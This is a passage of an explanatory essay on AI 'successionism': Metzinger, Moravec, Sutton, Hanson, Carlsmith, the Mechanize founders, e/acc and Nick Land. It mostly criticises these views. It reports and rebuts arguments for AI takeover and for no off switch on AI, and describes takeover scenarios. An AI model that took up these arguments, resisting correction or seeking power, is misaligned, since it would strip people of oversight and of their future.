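A man enjoying a walk in a forest meets a "forest successionist", who tells him that plastic plants and drones could give him more of everything he likes about it. The man says he prefers real plants. When the successionist asks why, he mentions their smell, their variety, the insects that live in them and the sound of leaves in the wind. The successionist promises artificial plants with more of each of these, and accuses him of robbing future generations of the finest plants imaginable.

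Most of us feel that the man is right, although he has lost the argument. He likes the forest, and any list of its features leaves something out. If we cannot say exactly what is good about a forest, we are even less likely to be able to say what is good about love or meaning. A machine civilisation that maximised the features on our list might lack what we cared about, and there might be nobody left to notice.

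Some readers were unconvinced. One commenter called plastic an unfair choice and described a forest that really would be better, with climbable trees the size of redwoods, peaches and walnuts, glowing mushrooms to light the paths, and no ticks. He pointed out that existing American forests are nothing like the original ones, since loggers have cut 96% of the old-growth redwoods on the West Coast. If someone could restore those forests in one sudden step, it would be odd to refuse because the change was artificial. Another commenter thought the forest successionist was clearly correct.

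The commenters are right that we can improve forests, and the parable would be a poor argument if it meant that nothing should ever change. But the man who designed the better forest said he would not want it to replace every forest on Earth, because variety is valuable. He would be delighted for it to exist somewhere, which is an argument for adding it to the world's forests rather than replacing them all with it.

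The parable has another limitation. The forest is good because the man enjoys it, so he is the natural judge of whether a substitute is as good. But a conscious machine's life could be good for the machine, whatever a human thought of it. The parable gives strong reason to worry that designers may leave out something important, but it does not show that a life they designed well would be worth less than ours.

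### Too much suffering to continue

A different argument for a world without humans starts from the claim that life is bad. In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, the German philosopher of mind Thomas Metzinger (2017) imagines a superintelligence that shares our values and understands ethics better than we do. Anti-natalism is the view that it is wrong to bring new people into existence.

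The superintelligence studies the creatures on Earth and finds that their lives almost always contain more bad than good, and that they suffer far more than they realise because evolution has made them good at deceiving themselves. It also finds that suffering is more than the opposite of happiness, because it comes with an urgent need for change. We recognise this when we consider helping someone in pain more important than cheering up someone who is already content. The superintelligence infers that, by our own standards, reducing suffering matters more than creating joy. Nobody suffers from not existing, so it concludes that it would be kindest if no more of us were born.

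Most people would reject this conclusion. Metzinger thinks this might be because evolution has built an "existence bias" into our nervous systems, a drive to keep existing almost regardless of the consequences. He predicts that humans would immediately declare war on the machine.

Whether a world without humans would be better depends heavily on how much weight we give to suffering. Suppose an average human life contains 3 units of happiness and 2 of suffering, for a welfare of 1. If suffering counts double, that welfare becomes −1, and an empty planet would be better than a populated one. Under the same weighting, the welfare of a machine life with 4 units of happiness and 2 of suffering falls from 2 to 0, so a trillion such lives would add no value.

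The argument is awkward for successionists because, while it may count against humans, it also counts against any successor that can suffer. Metzinger himself has long called for a moratorium on creating artificial consciousness, because copies of a suffering program could multiply misery enormously. On this reasoning, the safest successor would be a machine that felt nothing, which most conditional successionists would regard as worthless.

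Truthdig separates people who want *Homo sapiens* to disappear into two groups. One, which includes Shiller, wants to leave successors behind. The other wants no successors, and includes "efilists" (from "life" spelled backwards), a fringe movement of perhaps a few hundred people who would end all sentient life if they could. Shiller comes close to the second group in a footnote, where he suggests that replacing all animal life on Earth would be about as plausible as replacing humans, since it would end the immense suffering of wild animals. Unlike an efilist, though, he would put happy artificial creatures in their place.

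Metzinger presents his story as a possibility, not a forecast, and admits that its central premise may be false. Lives may be better than the superintelligence thinks, or it might be able to help us change our brains so that our lives became worth living, an alternative he calls "Scenario 2". Even then, he writes, humans would live among countless wild animals that perhaps no superintelligence could rescue.

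The most useful criticism comes from Gloor, who shares Metzinger's concern. In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger’s BAAN thought experiment*, published on the blog of a research group devoted to reducing suffering, Gloor agrees that existence bias is a sensible idea and that suffering may matter more than happiness. But he thinks the thought experiment leaves out people's goals and what gives their lives meaning. A woman who is writing a book or bringing up a child may have more bad hours than good ones and still want to go on, and she is not obviously mistaken.

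Gloor also doubts that a superintelligence could simply discover what our values imply. If it learned our values from what we choose, it would never find that we were biased in favour of existing, because we keep choosing to exist. It could instead work out what we would want if we were wiser and better informed, but there are many ways to do this, with different results. Its builders would have to pick one, and their choice might decide whether it recommended extinction. Its verdict would therefore not have the authority it has in Metzinger's story.

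For practical purposes, Gloor proposes that a plan for the future should have the broadest possible support, involve comparatively little suffering, and include safeguards in case it goes wrong. He thinks universal anti-natalism almost certainly fails the requirement of broad support. Scenario 2 could meet it if the resulting future looked good to people with very different values.

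## Are advanced AIs our children?

Shiller argues that people should give way to machines because the machines would be happier. Other successionists think of advanced AIs as humanity's children rather than strangers, and most parents hope that their children will outlive and outdo them.

### Moravec's mind children

Hans Moravec, who helped set up the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, popularized the idea of advanced AIs as our children in his book *Mind Children* (1988). *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, in The New Atlantis, quotes the book's forecast of a "postbiological" world in which humanity has been usurped by its "own artificial progeny".

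In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) calculated that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to do the work of a human retina, and about 10,000 times as many to do the work of a whole brain. The price of computing power had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years, so he expected a supercomputer to match the brain in a little over twenty years and a personal computer to match it in forty. He thought human culture could then develop without human biology, and our descendants would design children cleverer than themselves.

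Moravec did not want to be left behind. He thought a long life would lose much of its point if people spent it listening to brilliant machines explain their discoveries in baby talk. His solution was "transmigration", which most people now call uploading. A robot surgeon scans the top layer of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that imitates it. The patient can compare the program with the living tissue by pressing a button to switch between them. If the two feel the same, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue and moves on to the next layer. At the end the skull is empty, the old body dies, and the patient wakes up in a machine.

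Someone who uploads their mind joins the children instead of making way for them, but may not survive for long as the same person. Moravec expected uploaded minds to copy themselves, merge and trade memories until each remembered mostly other people's experiences, and he accepted that life, death and identity would lose their present meaning.

Moravec was also cheerful about the fate of humanity as a whole. *Superhumanism*, Charles Platt's 1995 profile for Wired, reports his forecast that by about 2040 robots would do every job at least as well as people. Taxes on robot-run companies would then support everyone from birth. But when a company went out of business and left its research robots unsupervised in space, they would compete, evolve rapidly and eventually want the Earth. Moravec did not think humanity would last long after that, but he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless".

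When Platt called this our demise, Moravec replied that the robots would be a continuation of us, and would not make us extinct any more than a new generation of children makes adults extinct. He thought the machines would be curious about their ancestors and might re-create our whole civilisation in a simulation, with everyone in it. He also saw little to regret in the end of what he called the "same old human soap opera".

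Moravec's own story undermines the comparison, because even if its household robots were our children, different robots inherit the Earth. People would bring up the household robots, which he imagined caring only about their owners' interests. The robots that take over come from an abandoned research station and owe much of their character to competition.

### Weizenbaum's attack

Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist, was one of Moravec's fiercest critics. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, but he later turned against much of his own field. He was a German Jew whose family had fled the Nazis in 1936. Platt reports that Weizenbaum considered *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. In *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, Bernhard Pörksen asked Weizenbaum to explain his equally harsh remark that Moravec was aiming at a "final solution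 to the question of humanity".

Weizenbaum saw in both Moravec's thinking and Nazism a contempt for human beings as they are, and a fantasy of a perfect new man that someone must create no matter what it takes, though he said he did not think Moravec was a Nazi. He was especially worried about metaphors. Nazi propaganda portrayed Jews as vermin, which made it easier to murder them. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, called the brain a "meat machine", and Weizenbaum pointed out that meat is dead and we can do what we like with it. He accepted that scientists need to compare people to machines, but he objected to the claim that people are *nothing more* than machines, because he thought it made the end of humanity seem bearable.

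The comparison with Nazism is unfair to Moravec, who did not propose to kill anyone and wanted people to be able to join the machines. But his claim that robots would be a continuation of us depends on an assumption Weizenbaum identified, that what matters about people is the information in their minds, which a machine could carry on. Someone who also values human bodies, or the particular people who are alive, will think that a great deal is lost if robots replace us.

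Weizenbaum also suspected that men in AI envied women's ability to bear children, and called this "uterine envy". Even if he was right about their motives, we still would not know whether an AI is like a child.

### Should parents have an off switch?

Sutton used the same comparison when he told Price that no parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. However, parents can do without a button partly because other people can restrain their children. A grown man who turns violent is about as strong as his neighbours, and police and courts can deal with him, but a superintelligence might be stronger than everyone who tried to stop it.

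In *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel questioned Sutton further about the comparison. Sutton, who thinks succession is inevitable, said we could choose whether to regard AIs as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to be horrified by them. There is some truth in this, since adoptive parents choose to treat a child as their own. But their choice does not determine whether the child will be kind, which was what worried Patel. He pointed out that the Nazis were human too, and that we would not want to hand power to a future generation of Nazis merely because they were our descendants.

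Sutton answered that most people have little influence over who runs the world anyway. He thought things were "pretty bad" at present, so he was open to change. Patel replied that a Russian in the 1900s could have said the same about the tsar, but should still have asked what kind of change was coming before supporting the Bolsheviks. Sutton agreed that we should try to make the future good, but he warned against feeling entitled to it because we were here first. He thought people should focus on their own lives and families, since insisting that the whole future go their way was "kind of aggressive" and would lead to conflict.

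Patel then used the comparison with children to argue against Sutton, saying that good parents do not plan their son's presidency but do try to give him sound values in case he becomes powerful. Sutton asked whether there were any values everyone could agree on. Patel said probably not, but that we can still teach children to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton accepted that people teach their children general principles, and added that any change should be voluntary rather than imposed. He still expected the children to develop values that would seem strange to their parents.

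These concessions matter more than Sutton's relaxed tone suggests. If we should teach AIs good principles, we also need to find out whether they have learned those principles, and to do so while we can still correct the AIs. And if change has to be voluntary, people must be able to refuse it. That requirement is hard to reconcile with his advice in Shanghai not to resist succession, and it gives people a reason to want something like the button.

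### Hanson on descendants and drift

Robin Hanson, an economist who worked in AI research from 1984 to 1993, means the comparison literally. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he defines our "genes" as whatever parts of us code for our behaviour and that of our descendants. He argues that for at least ten thousand years, most of these have been in culture rather than DNA. He says we are now giving AIs a tendency to value laughter, friendship, music, law and liberty, which they will pass on to the AIs they build, so they are "literally our descendants". Because natural selection favours creatures that favour their descendants, he thinks it would be an evolutionary mistake to fight AIs for being strange.

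Under this definition, an army that destroyed a city but kept its laws and songs would count as the citizens' descendants, yet the citizens would still have had good reason to defend the city. Natural selection also doesn't determine what we ought to want. People who use contraception go against it too, and few of us think they are making a mistake.

Hanson's other argument is stronger, because it works even if AIs are not our descendants. In a 2023 blog post, *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he observes that human cultures vary enormously and have changed at roughly the same rate as technology and the economy. He expects that rate to increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times the present rate, someone who lived to 80 would see 4,000 years' worth of change. Our biological descendants would soon have values very different from ours, and some of us might live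 to see them become more powerful than we are. Hanson concludes that much of the fear of AI is a fear of the future, which language models have suddenly made vivid.

*If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* turns this into an objection to doomers. Hanson argues that if they think training would probably produce joyless AIs that kill anyone weaker, they should expect the same of any descendants changed by training or natural selection, including human ones.

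In a dialogue in Frank Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Katja objects that an AI could have any values at all, while humans can't, perhaps because we are a particular kind of biological creature. Robin answers that people are highly plastic, and that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do. Both have a point, since cultures differ greatly in what they admire, but people in all of them feel pain and need company, and most love their children. An AI might not share any of these traits.

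### Is drift the same as replacement?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, considers what would follow if Hanson were right about drift. Hanson points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not force their values on us. Carlsmith thinks this is a poor test, because almost anyone is glad to have been created with the values they have. If we carelessly created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would also be glad to have their values.

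Carlsmith proposes asking instead whether the Greeks themselves would be glad of how values have changed, if they understood our reasons. Aristotle defended slavery, but perhaps we could have persuaded him that he was wrong. In that case, stopping later generations from abolishing it would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson does not think reasoning has done much to change people's values. If he is right, the Greeks might be horrified by us even after hearing our reasons, and we might be just as horrified by our descendants. Carlsmith sees no reason to welcome that. He thinks that if drift in human values would lead to a worthless future, we should worry about it as well as AI.

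Drift across generations normally has some safeguards that sudden replacement lacks. Parents and children live together for decades, so they can argue and compromise, and each generation changes only part of what it inherits. Panickssery accepted gradual change for a similar reason, as long as each generation endorsed the next. Very fast drift would weaken these safeguards, and Hanson asks how sure we are that human descendants would never kill their elders if drift were that fast. That possibility makes rapid human change look more dangerous, but it doesn't make AI safer.

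### How far does the comparison hold?

Parents and children have the same kind of body and brain, so parents can usually tell what will hurt or please a child. AIs share our writing and much of our culture, but not our biology. In *Robot* (1999), Moravec expected intelligent machines to "share our goals and values" because they would develop from us. Hanson expects AIs to think roughly as humans do because companies will design them for human jobs. Carlsmith thinks this needs more argument. An employee can do a job well without sharing the employer's values.

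AIs would also acquire their values differently from children. In 1989, Moravec suggested giving a robot a model of other minds and a "trouble" signal whenever it detected distress in one of them, so that it would learn to act kindly. Children learn kindness partly in this way, because seeing others cry upsets them. But most children are born with some of this sympathy, while engineers would have to build it into the robot and check that it worked as they intended. A robot might learn to stop people from showing distress instead of helping them.

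The comparison between AIs and children is weakest on the parents' survival. Parents grow old and die whether or not they have children, and a family continues through its children. Humanity has no fixed lifespan, so machines that displaced us would end a species that might otherwise have continued.

Hanson hopes that older minds could retire and live on their investments, though he admits this is far from certain. Carlsmith doubts that laws would still protect us once AIs held most of the hard power. A commenter on his essay replied that AIs might not unite against humans, just as clever people don't unite against everyone else. That would make an organised takeover less likely, but humans could still lose their place without one, as in Critch's forecast of an economy that no longer needs them.

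A far smaller share of the people affected would have a say in creating advanced AI than in having a child. A couple can have a child without asking the neighbours, since the child will not normally take over the neighbours' homes. A few companies are building advanced AI, and everyone would have to live with the result. Moravec told Platt that the free market would give people a choice, because they could decide whether to buy each new generation of robots. But buying a robot to clean the house is not agreeing to give its successors the planet, and people who never bought one would lose the planet too. When Platt asked about those who did not want this kind of progress, Moravec said they would get used to it.

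AI designers may also have much more power over a mind's character than parents do. Sutton told Patel that people can make children without understanding how intelligence works, but that designers will understand the minds they make and be able to change them. He regards this shift as one of the great transitions in the history of the universe. If he is right, an AI is less like a child, and its makers are more responsible for how it turns out than parents are.

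C. S. Lewis worried about this kind of power in *The Abolition of Man*, which Carlsmith's *On the abolition of man* discusses at length. Lewis imagined a generation of "conditioners" who could choose the values of everyone who came after them. He compared good teachers to grown birds teaching young ones to fly, and conditioners to poultry-keepers, who shape their birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. He thought the conditioners would be tyrants unless both they and the people they shaped answered to an objective morality.

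Carlsmith thinks Lewis overlooked the difference between choosing which being to create and changing one that already exists. In his example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who wants only to make paperclips. You divert it to another button, which creates Bob, who loves joy and is glad to exist. You have not brainwashed Alice, because she never existed. You would have if she had existed and you had broken into her house and rewired her brain. Nor does knowing what Bob would choose make him less free.

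Bringing up a child falls between these cases. A young child is partly clay, in Carlsmith's phrase, and has no settled values for a parent to consult. Parents therefore can't avoid shaping their children, just as AI companies can't avoid shaping AIs. If companies don't choose an AI's values carefully, those values will depend on whatever training is quickest or most profitable. But Carlsmith notes that AI training today is not much like creating Bob from scratch, and that it raises more serious worries about brainwashing.

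### What would we owe our mind children?

If AIs can suffer, it would be wrong to torment them whether or not they are our children. If the comparison to children holds, their makers would also have a parent's responsibility for beings that did not ask to exist, and should not create them carelessly. Parents also have duties to other people, and someone who raised a dangerous child and gave him a weapon would share the blame for what he did.

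Even if AIs were our children in every sense, they would be entitled to a place in the family, but not to inherit everything or replace the rest of us. Children usually inherit from their own parents after the parents have died, and they share the estate with their siblings. They have no claim to their parents' house while their parents are living in it. Humanity also has human children, who would have at least as strong a claim to the future as AIs.

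In *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the series that includes both of his essays discussed here, Carlsmith (2024) looks for a position between controlling AIs completely and letting them go. He begins with Timothy Treadwell, an environmental activist who tried to live gently among grizzly bears until one ate him. In a Stanford lecture on the series, Carlsmith said that AIs, like bears, could deserve our respect and still kill us.

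He also worries about people who respond to this danger by trying to control everything. Doomers fear an AI that would seize power to arrange the whole universe according to its own values. Humans who tried to do the same with their values would be behaving much like that AI.

Carlsmith suggests drawing on the ways people already live with those who have different values. If your neighbour spends his time on a pointless hobby in his own backyard, you leave him alone, even if you could think of a better use for the space, but not if he is torturing someone there. Carlsmith would accept some deliberate influence on the values of future minds, but he wants us to distinguish rational persuasion from brainwashing, as we do with people. He thinks companies already do things to AIs that we would find unacceptable if done to humans, and that this may become a serious wrong if AIs turn out to have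 moral status.

Carlsmith's position allows for more control than Sutton's, since a person can respect a bear and still keep a fence between them. It also rules out treating AIs as raw material for whatever future we want. But it leaves open how much freedom to give a particular AI, and when. Neighbours can usually be tolerant because none of them could overpower the whole street, whereas a superintelligence might be able to. Carlsmith says that preventing AIs from killing people is mainly a technical problem, which depends on learning to understand AI systems and predict what they will do.

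## Is replacement inevitable, and would that justify it?

Carlsmith assumes that people can still choose how much freedom to give AIs, but many successionists think AI will take over no matter what we do. Some conclude that we should stop resisting and welcome it. This argument conflates the prediction that replacement will happen with the claims that resistance is futile and that the outcome is good. The prediction could be true even if both of those claims are false.

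### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton set out the clearest argument for the prediction in his interview with Patel:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will inevitably gain resources and power.

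Sutton concluded that succession to AI or AI-augmented humans is inevitable. Patel accepted all four steps of his argument. Sutton acknowledged that some possible outcomes would be bad.

The first step is true, and it makes any agreement about AI harder, because each side may suspect the others of cheating. But people can hold back a technology without a world government. No country has gone ahead with cloning humans, although no single authority could have stopped them all. Only a few companies can now build the most advanced AI, so an agreement would not have to bind all of humanity.

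The human brain is good evidence for the second step, since it shows that matter can be intelligent. However, "eventually" gives no date. According to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*, Sutton had put the chance of something like human-level AI at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040. He also told Patel that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are the wrong place to start. In his view, they imitate what people say but have no goals of their own and can't learn from experience whether they were right. If he is wrong about this, companies may build a superintelligence without the understanding of intelligence that he hopes designers will have, and AI could then take over sooner than he expects.

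Games provide some evidence for the third step. AlphaGo beat the best human Go players, and a later version, AlphaZero, learned without any human examples and beat AlphaGo every time. Human ability was evidently not a limit in Go, and it probably isn't one elsewhere. But when Sutton says researchers won't stop, he is predicting what people will choose to do. Companies have strong commercial reasons to continue, but Sutton can't assume that no one could persuade or force them to stop, because that is part of what he is trying to show.

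The fourth step is the weakest. Humans dominate other animals largely because we are cleverer, but the cleverest humans seldom run countries, because power also depends on laws, armies, property and loyalty. Sutton himself told Patel that most people have no influence over who controls atom bombs. He could reply that the gap between a superintelligence and us would be larger than the gap between any genius and other people. That is a reasonable worry if the AI wants power and is free to pursue it, but an obedient AI would make its owners more powerful instead.

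Sutton also described how a superintelligence might lose its mind by learning from copies of itself. It could send the copies out to study different subjects and then absorb what they had learned, but that material might contain viruses or hidden goals.

Even if all four steps are correct, they show only that AIs or augmented humans will hold power, not that ordinary humans will disappear. A world run by people with brain implants would fulfil Sutton's prediction.

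He called the four steps "clear and sure to happen", but a chain of likely steps can have a fairly unlikely conclusion. Suppose we give each step a 90% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold. The chance that all four hold is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66.

If we lower the probability of the last step to 50%, the result is about 36%. To be 95% sure of the conclusion, we would need to be almost 99% sure of each step. These figures are invented, and AI could also displace us by a route that Sutton does not describe. A 36% chance of losing control of the world would be far from inevitability, but it would still be a very good reason to act.

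### Can people refuse a technology?

A more general argument is that people have never had much choice about which technologies to develop. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can only delay its arrival at the bottom. The three founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. Fortune reports that the head of the campaign group PauseAI US called Besiroglu a traitor for leaving Epoch AI, the research institute he co-founded, to start the company. The essay ends with an invitation to apply for a job at Mechanize. The founders' interest in the conclusion is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it does not refute it.

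They say that inventions depend on earlier inventions and tend to appear soon after they become possible. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. The pattern may hold for AI too. By their estimate, the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

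These examples show that stopping one inventor rarely stops an invention. But Hall and Héroult were both trying to succeed, so their case doesn't show what happens when most of the people who could invent something agree not to. The sample is also biased, since we can list the inventions that two people made independently but not those that nobody pursued.

Barnett and colleagues also point out that the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, currency, tax officials and cities built on grids. This is strong evidence that societies with similar problems find similar solutions. But when Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519, the Spanish had steel and guns and the Aztecs did not, so the difference in timing mattered enormously to the Aztecs even if both societies were following the same path of technological development.

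Barnett and colleagues accept that people have restrained some technologies, and they explain each case. The United States nearly stopped building nuclear power stations because it could burn coal and gas instead. Human cloning has been feasible for only about a generation, and would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They think restraint fails when a technology gives its users a quick and overwhelming advantage that nothing else provides. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s, the American government tried to restrict strong encryption, but gave up within five years as the software spread over the internet.

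Their main example is nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite international efforts to prevent it. The example only partly supports their argument. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Nine have it today, South Africa has dismantled its own, and the world's stockpile is far below its Cold War peak. No one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Biological weapons are weaker evidence for restraint, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning them and then ran a huge secret programme. Governments have sometimes limited even very powerful weapons, but not reliably.

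The nuclear comparison has another weakness. A government wants a nuclear bomb because it can control when the bomb is used. An AI that obeyed its owner would offer a similar advantage, but one that seized power for itself would not. So even if nobody can refuse a technology that makes its users much stronger, companies and governments have good reason to refuse one that would remove them from power. They might still build it by mistake, because they may not be able to tell which kind of AI they are building.

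Barnett and colleagues' claim is also narrower than human replacement. They say machines will eventually do every job. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time, while a company could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. This is a good argument that employers will prefer robots, but people could lose their jobs and still be alive and govern themselves. Barnett and colleagues give separate reasons for wanting full automation, mainly medical cures and material abundance, so they don't rely on its inevitability to show that it would be good.

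### Dissipative adaptation and effective accelerationism

Some accelerationists think the pressure towards AI comes from physics. *The no-human future* (2026), an Aeon essay by the philosopher Vincent Lê, traces effective accelerationism, or e/acc, to two pseudonymous Twitter users, "Beff Jezos" and "Bayeslord", who coined the term in 2022. Beff Jezos is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Verdon draws on the work of Jeremy England, then a physicist at MIT.

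A cup of coffee left alone cools until it matches the room. England (2015), in *Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly*, is concerned with matter that keeps receiving energy from outside, as the Earth does from the Sun. He starts from a formula that Gavin Crooks derived in 1999. It compares the probability of a series of tiny changes with the probability of the same series happening backwards, when the outside force also runs backwards:

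P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^(Q / kT)

Q is the heat that the forward series releases, T is the temperature of the surroundings, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. If Q is ten times kT, the forward series is about 22,000 times as likely as the reverse. Changes that release a lot of heat are therefore very unlikely to reverse.

England uses this to suggest how matter might organise itself. A clump of particles absorbs energy, which pushes it over a barrier into a new arrangement. If the energy then escapes as heat, the clump cannot use it to go back. After many such changes, the clump's shape tends to resemble those in which it absorbed and released energy well, and it may look designed for its surroundings. England calls this dissipative adaptation.

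One of his examples is an experiment with small molecules that stack into fibres. The fibres grow from their ends, so each break creates more places for growth. When the researchers shook the mixture for days, a slower-growing type of fibre began to compete with a faster one because it snapped more easily. The fibres that made better use of the energy from the shaking multiplied.

Verdon extended the idea from molecules to civilisations. Life is good at capturing energy and giving it off as heat, and he thinks that intelligence, markets and AI are even better at it. He and Bayeslord wrote in their founding notes in 2022 that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations that use more energy. On this view, we ought to accelerate, and people who want to slow AI down are working against thermodynamics.

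The extension departs from England's physics well before it concludes that there is a duty. In his full formula, the likelihood of an arrangement depends on its history of absorbing energy, how much energy it stores, and how easily the particles can get into it. The history of absorbing energy decides which arrangement is likelier only when the arrangements are otherwise equal. England assumes there are many such arrangements, but calls this a speculative hypothesis that researchers must test in each system. Quanta Magazine's *A New Physics Theory of Life* (2014) similarly describes the effect as something that will "often" happen.

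Physicists have no general law that matter gives off as much energy as it can. Ilya Prigogine showed that some systems close to equilibrium settle into the state that produces the *least* entropy, a measure of disorder. Giving off heat is also not the same as being intelligent, since a house fire gives off much more heat than a person does. Jeremy England is careful not to equate the two. Nautilus' *How Do You Say Life in Physics* (2016) reports that he avoids words such as "consciousness" and "information" because they are too loaded.

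Nobody can disobey the laws of thermodynamics. A data centre obeys them whether it is running or switched off, so they give us no reason to prefer one over the other. Verdon could reply that civilisations which use less energy will lose out to those which use more. That may be true, but it is a claim about competition, much like Barnett and colleagues' claim, and England's formula does not establish it.

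Verdon has come close to endorsing human replacement. The 2022 notes say that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biology as the carrier of intelligence and life. They describe Beff as a post-humanist who thinks intelligence must move into non-biological forms to reach the stars. Someone could want this and still expect humans to keep living on Earth. The notes do not call for human extinction, but they give no reason to prevent it if machines carry on intelligence and life.

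Other supporters of e/acc have different hopes. The Irish Times' *Elon Musk sees humanity’s purpose as a facilitator of superintelligent AI* (2025) distinguishes a utopian version, in which superintelligence cures diseases and ends scarcity, from a darker one that dwells on AI's superiority to humanity. The investor Marc Andreessen belongs with the utopians. Lê quotes his claim that the union of technology and capital "may be the most pro-human thing there is".

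### Nick Land and runaway capital

Andreessen has also called the English philosopher Nick Land a "patron saint" of his thinking, according to The Spectator's *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*. It is a strange choice because Land thinks humans work for the machines, which is the opposite of Andreessen's view that all the machines work for us.

Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick in the 1990s and later became a leading figure on the anti-democratic right. Lê explains that Land has always wanted to attack human narcissism, our habit of treating reality as if it revolved around us. Around 1988 he hoped for an insurrection against capitalism. By 1993 he had decided that capitalism would do more than any rebel to remove humans from the centre of things, because it would eventually produce a superintelligence.

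Land, in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, describes capitalism as a positive feedback process, in which trade pays for industry, industry creates more to trade, and each round makes the next one bigger. A thermostat, by contrast, uses negative feedback to keep a room at about the same temperature. Land thinks capitalism serves no purpose except its own growth, and writes that "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master." He also thinks events now move too fast for institutions to make decisions about them, so by the time people debate acceleration it is probably too late.

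Land had put the idea more wildly in "Machinic Desire", an essay that d'Ancona's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* dates to 1993. The version in *Fanged Noumena* describes the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space". The invader has to build itself out of its enemy's resources, meaning us. To show how this might work, Land borrows a theory that life began with crystals in clay, which were the first things to copy themselves and helped to assemble the parts of DNA. DNA later no longer needed the crystals and replaced them. Moravec had already suggested that machines might replace us in the same way.

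Taken literally, an invasion from the future requires causes that come after their effects, and Land gives no evidence that such causes exist. The feedback is real, however. Companies that profit from AI buy more computers, which help them build better AI and make more profit. Critch's forecast of an economy that no longer needs people relies on a similar process, but doesn't require the future to cause the past. Positive feedback does not last forever. Bacteria in a dish multiply until they run out of food, and an AI boom needs electricity, chips and investors who expect a return. It also operates under property and contract laws, which governments can change.

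Compact's *The Dialectic of Dark Enlightenment* treats Land's theory as a form of historical determinism in which the final moment is already set. If we know in advance where history is going, we can interpret every setback as a detour, and no event could count against the theory. In 2013, the accelerationist Alex Williams objected in e-flux that capitalism had stopped producing the innovation Land expected. Recent progress in AI has weakened that objection, but it doesn't show that capitalism has a destination. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Noys (2025), who gave the movement its name, doubts that many accelerationists are left. He is mainly thinking of those who hoped for a future after capitalism, so his remark applies less to Silicon Valley.

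Science and Culture quotes Lê's conclusion that a future without humans is "something joyous" for Land, and that all we can contribute is to get out of the way. But Land also says the process leading there has no purpose beyond growing. If so, it is hard to see why anyone should make way for it, since a tumour also grows for no further purpose.

### From "will" to "should"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the philosopher David Hume noticed that writers on morality often begin by describing how things are and then tell us how they ought to be, without explaining the step. To derive a duty from facts, we also need a premise about what is good or right.

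In the abstract of a talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton suggests that AI is bound to be the universe's next major advance and concludes that we should welcome it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". The argument also needs the premise that we should embrace whatever is inevitable. Hardly anyone believes this, since it would mean embracing the fact that the Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable.

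He gave Patel a grander version, in which the universe passes through four great stages, from dust to stars, then to planets and life, and finally to things that intelligent beings design. But the order in which things appeared doesn't show that the later ones are better or should replace the earlier ones. Planets, for example, aren't better than stars just because they came later.

Sutton has other reasons for his optimism. He thinks people have tried to understand the mind for thousands of years, and that succeeding would be a triumph. Understanding the mind is valuable and may justify building intelligent machines, but it doesn't require those machines to replace us.

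A more modest argument is that we may as well accept what we can't prevent. This can be good advice for someone with an incurable illness. But accepting an event is different from approving of it, and neither is a reason to hurry it along. If replacement were certain, nobody would have a duty to bring it about, since it would happen without their help.

Resisting replacement may also be worthwhile even if it eventually fails, just as doctors are useful even though all their patients eventually die. If AI were bound to take over, a fifty-year delay would let most of today's adults live out their lives before it happened. It would also give researchers time to influence what sort of AI took over. When automation happens and what it is like may matter more to people than whether it happens at all, though Barnett and colleagues say the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others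 to do so.

### Predictions that help themselves come true

In the essay "Hypervirus", Land wrote that anticipating a trend accelerates it. He and his colleagues at Warwick called this kind of idea a "hyperstition", which O'Sullivan, in *Accelerationism, Hyperstition and Myth-Science*, discusses as an element of culture that makes itself real. A simple example is a rumour that a bank will fail, which leads its customers to withdraw their money until it fails.

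Belief in the inevitability of AI could work in the same way. Suppose two companies must each decide whether to stop building a dangerous AI. Each values the outcomes as follows: 3 if both stop, 2 if it continues alone, 1 if both continue, and 0 if it stops while its rival continues. Let q be the probability that the rival stops. Then

value of stopping = 3q

value of continuing = 2q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + q.

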